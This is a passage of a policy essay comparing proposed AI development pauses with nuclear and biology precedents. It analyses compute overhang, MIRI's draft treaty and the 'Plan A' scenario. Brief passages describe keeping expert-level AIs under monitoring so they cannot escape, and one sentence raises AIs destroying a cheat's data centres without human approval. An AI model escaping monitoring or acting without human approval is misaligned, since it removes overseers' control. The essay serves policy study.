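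The nuclear case is less encouraging, because the failed pause made the same kind of pause harder to repeat. After the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer one without inspection. Yet the three powers agreed on a treaty the following year, after nearly three years of negotiating without testing had shown them what they could and couldn't verify. The Soviet Union had at first tied a test ban to general disarmament, according to American diplomats' recollections in ADST (2016), and separating the two took years of negotiation.

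The nuclear test-ban negotiations lasted almost five years, from October 1958 to August 1963, and produced only a partial ban. That is two years longer than in the earlier example of slow AI negotiations, which strengthens the case for starting talks early.

### Why the bursts differed

The gain-of-function pause ended in 2017 with no clear sign of a burst of research. The review group's four cases suggest that federally funded work of the most dangerous kind restarted slowly, though a narrow definition may have kept other projects out of the count. Nuclear testing, by contrast, resumed in 1961 with a burst of tests. The most likely reason for the difference is that the US government had withdrawn funding from the virus experiments, so researchers moved to other subjects, while both superpowers kept paying their bomb designers throughout the test moratorium and halted only the explosions.

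A cap on large AI training runs would resemble the nuclear-testing moratorium if chip production and research on methods continued, while a pause that also cut investment would resemble the gain-of-function funding pause. These precedents therefore support the overhang objection most strongly against a cap on training runs alone.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Asilomar moratorium depended on a small community of scientists. A few of them could write a letter that nearly everyone in the field would read, and anyone who ignored it risked losing grants and their colleagues' respect. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a handful of companies, so persuading their leaders might be equally quick. But an AI company can ignore its peers' disapproval as long as it has customers and investors, and it can keep its results secret.

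The larger difference between Asilomar and AI is money. The Asilomar statement noted that the new methods had no practical application yet, and the first company built around them, Genentech, opened in 1976. NIH then relaxed its rules as the industry grew, but the evidence on safety justified this, so the case doesn't show that money corrupted the rules. AI is past the stage biology was at in 1974, so its developers would have to stop something that already earns billions, which the biologists never had to do.

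A country could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away without the other side's permission. Training a model produces no fallout or shock wave, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In this respect, AI training is closer to underground nuclear testing, which the 1963 test ban treaty didn't prohibit.

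Testing then moved underground. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, and weapons kept improving, while the fallout that had alarmed the public largely disappeared. An AI agreement that covered only the runs inspectors can easily see could similarly lead developers to shift their effort to smaller clusters and better methods.

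## Proposals to prepare a halt now and use it later

Under several proposals, governments would first build the means to halt AI development, such as a register of chips, a corps of inspectors and laws that bind developers, and would use them once enough people agreed that the time had come. If this works, nobody has to decide today whether the pause should be early or late. By contrast, the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 and only afterwards worked out what they could verify.

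### Tools without a stop

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, calls only for preparation. It sets no start date or trigger for a halt and no cap, so progress in chips, methods and models would continue while engineers develop the tools for a halt. Even someone opposed to ever using those tools could sign it.

Amodei asked for more that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the public learned of it three weeks later. Embedded evaluators would probably have noticed at once, but they could not have prevented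 it.

Amodei later proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, which would slow progress rather than stop it. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and danger begins at 100 times today's level. Without a limit, danger begins after 1.7 years, and researchers have ten months with models between 10 and 100 times today's level. Halving the speed of progress doubles both figures, to 3.4 years and 20 months. A complete pause of 1.7 years starting now would delay the danger just as long, but researchers would still have only ten months with the near-dangerous models, or less if progress sped up afterward to catch up. The slower pace is therefore better if those models are the most useful for safety research.

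A speed limit can still create overhang. If it applied only to models while chips, spending and methods grew at the old rate, developers could improve their systems by another factor of 100 when the law lapsed. A speed limit is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a large training run is under way but would need a good measure of capability to tell half speed from full speed. Capability estimates for the strongest models in early 2026 were uncertain by several doublings.

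### A ban that builds up in stages

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and inspectors would check that developers used only permitted methods. Frontier models already exceeded the ceiling when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

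Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a 16-chip cluster would need 18 days for a training run of 10²² operations and about five years for one of 10²⁴. The limit on clusters therefore backs up the limit on training, at least until better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs.

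Under the treaty, governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions as political support grew. They would use their own judgment to decide when to halt, since the draft does not tie the halt to any test result. MIRI thinks waiting for such a result would be a mistake, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. The draft is a plan for an early pause, but the pause could still come late if political support grew slowly.

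The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. MIRI accepts that leaders might abandon the treaty earlier if they feared a secret project more than an open race.

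### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, a "Plan A" in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode on the plan, report that its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

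In the scenario, a series of alarming events convinces the US government that it is losing control. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare.

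After a temporary shutdown, both countries allow AI to advance under a shared ceiling on capability, which they raise together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Guarded data centres and constant monitoring are meant to keep these systems from escaping or doing harm, since the plan does not assume that they are trustworthy. Its authors think such control is possible at this level but not with superintelligence. Billions of copies then work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence resumes.

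Plan A therefore uses an early agreement to make a late pause possible. The first shutdown begins when politicians are alarmed enough. The long stop begins when AI reaches a chosen level of ability, as in an if-then halt, but by then both governments already control the chips, so neither has to negotiate inspections while a dangerous model is running.

Alexander gives several reasons for not freezing AI completely in 2029. Arms control agreements eventually break down, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might give their owner a decisive military advantage after a little more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also let small groups carry out dangerous training runs. He concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, before it fails.

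The plan slows improvements in methods but lets the stock of chips grow enormously. Companies may study new algorithms, but they have to publish them, and regulators ban those that look too dangerous. In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project said it wanted progress to come mainly from compute because the deal had to be reversible. Governments could undo a buildup of chips by destroying them, but people would still know any new algorithms. A secret stock of 100,000 chips also gives less of an advantage when everyone else has far more.

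Publication is supposed to make research on methods less profitable, since rivals can copy the results. One of the plan's authors has conceded that the plan would have to rely mainly on regulation. A reader of the announcement doubted that regulators could manage this. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother to use. By the time an overstretched American agency works out that the method also makes the model more capable, other companies have copied it. The reader thought such regulation could at most halve the speed of progress.

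| Proposal | Start and trigger | What it caps | What keeps growing | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Preparation now, no trigger for a halt | Nothing | Chips, methods and models | There is no halt to end |
| Amodei's essays | Outside evaluators now, a speed limit once it becomes law | The speed at which AI improves itself | Chips, and models more slowly | Lawmakers change the limit |
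| MIRI's draft treaty | In stages, as political support grows | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Monitored chips that run existing models | When alignment and other safeguards are well established |
| Plan A | A US-China deal around 2029, then a long stop at top-expert level | Capability and dangerous methods | Chips, and published methods that nobody may use | Handover to aligned AI, around 2040 |

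### The dry tinder problem

Tom Davidson raises the overhang objection against this design in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Plan A stops software progress around 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did most AI research themselves. It then multiplies the compute that an explosion could use if the deal collapsed. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden equipment for studying fire.

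In the plan, the world's stock of compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year, or about fivefold, from 2030 to 2033. That makes 2.1 factors of ten in three years, which Davidson rounds to 100 times. Another year at that rate, followed by six years at 0.2, adds 1.9 factors of ten, or roughly 100 times again. He also uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The speed-up is then

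*S* = 5ᵏ

where *k* is the number of factors of ten by which compute has grown since 2030. After two factors of ten, *S* is 25, and after four it is 625, or about 600 in Davidson's rounding. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The plan gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for annual growth after 2034, and across that range the speed-up for 2040 runs from about 240 to 1,600.

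The fivefold figure is the weakest step in this calculation. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and Davidson applies the estimate to a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Gan, whose model appeared earlier, assumes that a laboratory needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so a tenfold increase in compute would speed up research by a factor of only 3.2.

Some research also takes a fixed amount of time. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to show a result, extra compute doesn't make it faster. AI systems might find ways to avoid many such delays, but they would have to avoid nearly all of them to compress a year into a day. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the year's work, about five weeks, cannot be sped up.

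| Compute compared with 2030 | Length at 5x per tenfold | Length at 3.2x per tenfold | Length at 5x, with a tenth of the work fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (no growth) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 100x (2033) | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10,000x (2040) | 14 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |

Even the mildest of these assumptions shortens the explosion from a year to a few weeks, so the criticism doesn't depend on the exact figure. But the difference between 14 hours and five weeks matters a great deal to a government trying to stop a cheat, because in five weeks it might detect the violation, consult its allies and act.

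Banned methods add to the danger because everyone can read them, so a country that broke the deal could put years of forbidden improvements to use at once. More countries and companies than in 2030 would also own enough compute for an intelligence explosion. Each would be tempted to cheat first, knowing that a rival might cheat and win within weeks.

Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the deal, 10% if the deal holds, and 80% if it collapses after chips have piled up. The deal then reduces the risk as long as the chance of collapse is below 57%. If the three risks are instead 10%, 5% and 50%, the chance of collapse has to be below 11%. The more dangerous people think the present course is, the more fragile a deal they can accept. Davidson himself is sympathetic to Plan A and thinks some slowdown will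 be necessary.

### Destroying the chips of a country that cheats

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. A government that broke the deal would lose its compute before it could gain much from cheating.

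Davidson doubts that this would work. If detection took several days, a fast intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its best models and methods to a safe place. He worries most that the other government would not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence holds because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. But under Plan A, if the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Fear of this retaliation would discourage China from punishing the violation.

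Punishment could also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's active compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If both sides' data centres were destroyed, only stored chips would remain, and 80% of those are American and 8% Chinese. China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' total to a tenth of it. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

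Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also points to this threat of destruction as the plan's answer to Davidson. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls Davidson's criticism constructive but replies at length only to Krier, who had argued that the plan would push countries into a more dangerous race. The group answered that any race after the deal would be easier to manage, because governments would have the machinery to slow down and coordinate. That is true as long as the machinery still works, but in Davidson's scenario a country has evaded the monitoring or its rival has decided not to respond.

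### Capping chips instead of methods

Davidson leans towards the opposite design, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let methods advance slowly. In the table above, the stock of compute would stay at 1x and an explosion would still take a year, minus any time the new methods saved. He also argues that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments can build more chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy chips they have already built.

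He sees two serious drawbacks. Smaller, more efficient models may have to reason in internal numbers that people cannot follow, while larger ones can reason in readable text. Methods also leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that progress in methods is less predictable. A new kind of system that learned from far fewer examples could arrive with little warning, and presidents would have to argue about which research to forbid.

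Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wanted to dismantle the chip industry altogether. The reader expected that if governments destroyed many existing chips, the chip factories and their machines, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. If the agreement collapsed, governments could use that time to revive it. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that any hidden chips would become far more valuable once the others were gone.

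MIRI also considered decommissioning but rejected it so that people could keep using existing models. Its treaty would track new chips but not ban their manufacture, so some hardware overhang would build up under it too. The treaty would restrict new methods more tightly than Plan A, because it bans the research itself, whereas Plan A allows research and bans the use of dangerous results.

Belrose and others directed the overhang objection at early pauses, but it can also apply to late ones. Plan A's long stop comes late and could release far more unused compute than the two-year cap described earlier. Anyone who uses the objection to argue for a late pause therefore also has to say what will happen to chips during that pause.

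### The rush before an announced pause

Preparing a halt gives developers notice, and they may speed up before it begins. The United States and the Soviet Union both more than doubled their nuclear tests in 1958, when they expected to stop testing. An AI company that expects a cap at the level of the strongest existing model has a good reason to want to own that model when the cap begins.

Suppose governments announce a pause two years ahead, and developers respond by raising the growth of effective compute from 15-fold to 20-fold a year. By the start of the pause, effective compute will have grown 400-fold instead of 225-fold. The extra factor of 1.8 equals about two and a half months of progress at the original rate. That is a small loss if the pause lasts ten years, but if AI becomes dangerous at 300-fold, the faster growth will take developers past that point before the pause starts.

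A fixed ceiling such as MIRI's doesn't remove the incentive to rush if existing models remain legal, because a company that finished a very strong model the day before the ban took effect could sell it for decades. Governments could deal with this by allowing only models finished before the ban was announced. Plan A reduces the reward for rushing because its ceiling rises and rivals can read each other's methods, so a company that rushed would not stay ahead for long.

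Announcing a halt in advance could also slow developers down. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and investors may not fund one if they expect governments to restrict its use. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader guessed that the fall in share prices on news of the deal would be 30 to 50% as large as the fall on news that governments were going to dismantle the chip industry. Another thought this estimate was probably too high. A rush seems likely with six months' notice, since developers would mostly use the chips they already had, but with five years' notice they would need new investment, so the loss of investors might matter more.

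Advance notice of a halt also helps governments that want to cheat, since they can buy and hide chips before the register opens. This is a reason to register chips before discussing the date of a halt.

### Who decides to use the machinery

Preparation shortens the time between a decision to stop and the actual halt. In an earlier example, danger was two years away but an agreement took three years to reach, so the pause came a year too late. If two of those three years were needed to develop monitoring equipment and train inspectors, governments that had done this work in advance could begin a halt one year after deciding on it. The halt would come in time if they decided within the first year.

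Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A takes the decision too much for granted. Winning an election on the issue would not give a president control of privately owned laboratories. Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The AI Futures Project says that a president can already take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or block its models with export controls. The Fable 5 order supports the claim about export controls. But powers that can stop a company for a few weeks are a weak basis for an agreement that must last more than ten years and survive several presidents.

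Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that governments would stop even if they had good evidence and a working mechanism for halting development. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then push ahead. He thinks Plan A would probably fail as written, but that trying it need not be fatal, because the attempt could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down completely.

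Governments can try to make part of the decision in advance. Davidson suggests that as compute accumulates, highly reliable AI systems could destroy a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck most of two economies. Leaders would also have to agree to install such a system, so they would face much the same decision earlier. Less drastically, permission for frontier training could expire every few months unless both governments renewed it. Development would then stop if they failed to agree, whereas under most other arrangements it would continue.

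Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who worked on Plan A, argues in the same collection of reactions that a partial version would still be useful, because verification and transparency achieve a lot without the rest. This is the best argument for starting on the tools before anyone agrees about the halt, but the tools would still have to be ready before dangerous AI arrives. If work on the monitoring equipment began in early 2027 and took one to two years, the equipment would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029. Under Ben's forecast of dangerous AI in about 2040, the work could wait a decade. Under Ana's forecast of spring 2028, the equipment would be ready just in time at best, and it would help only if both governments had already agreed to use it.
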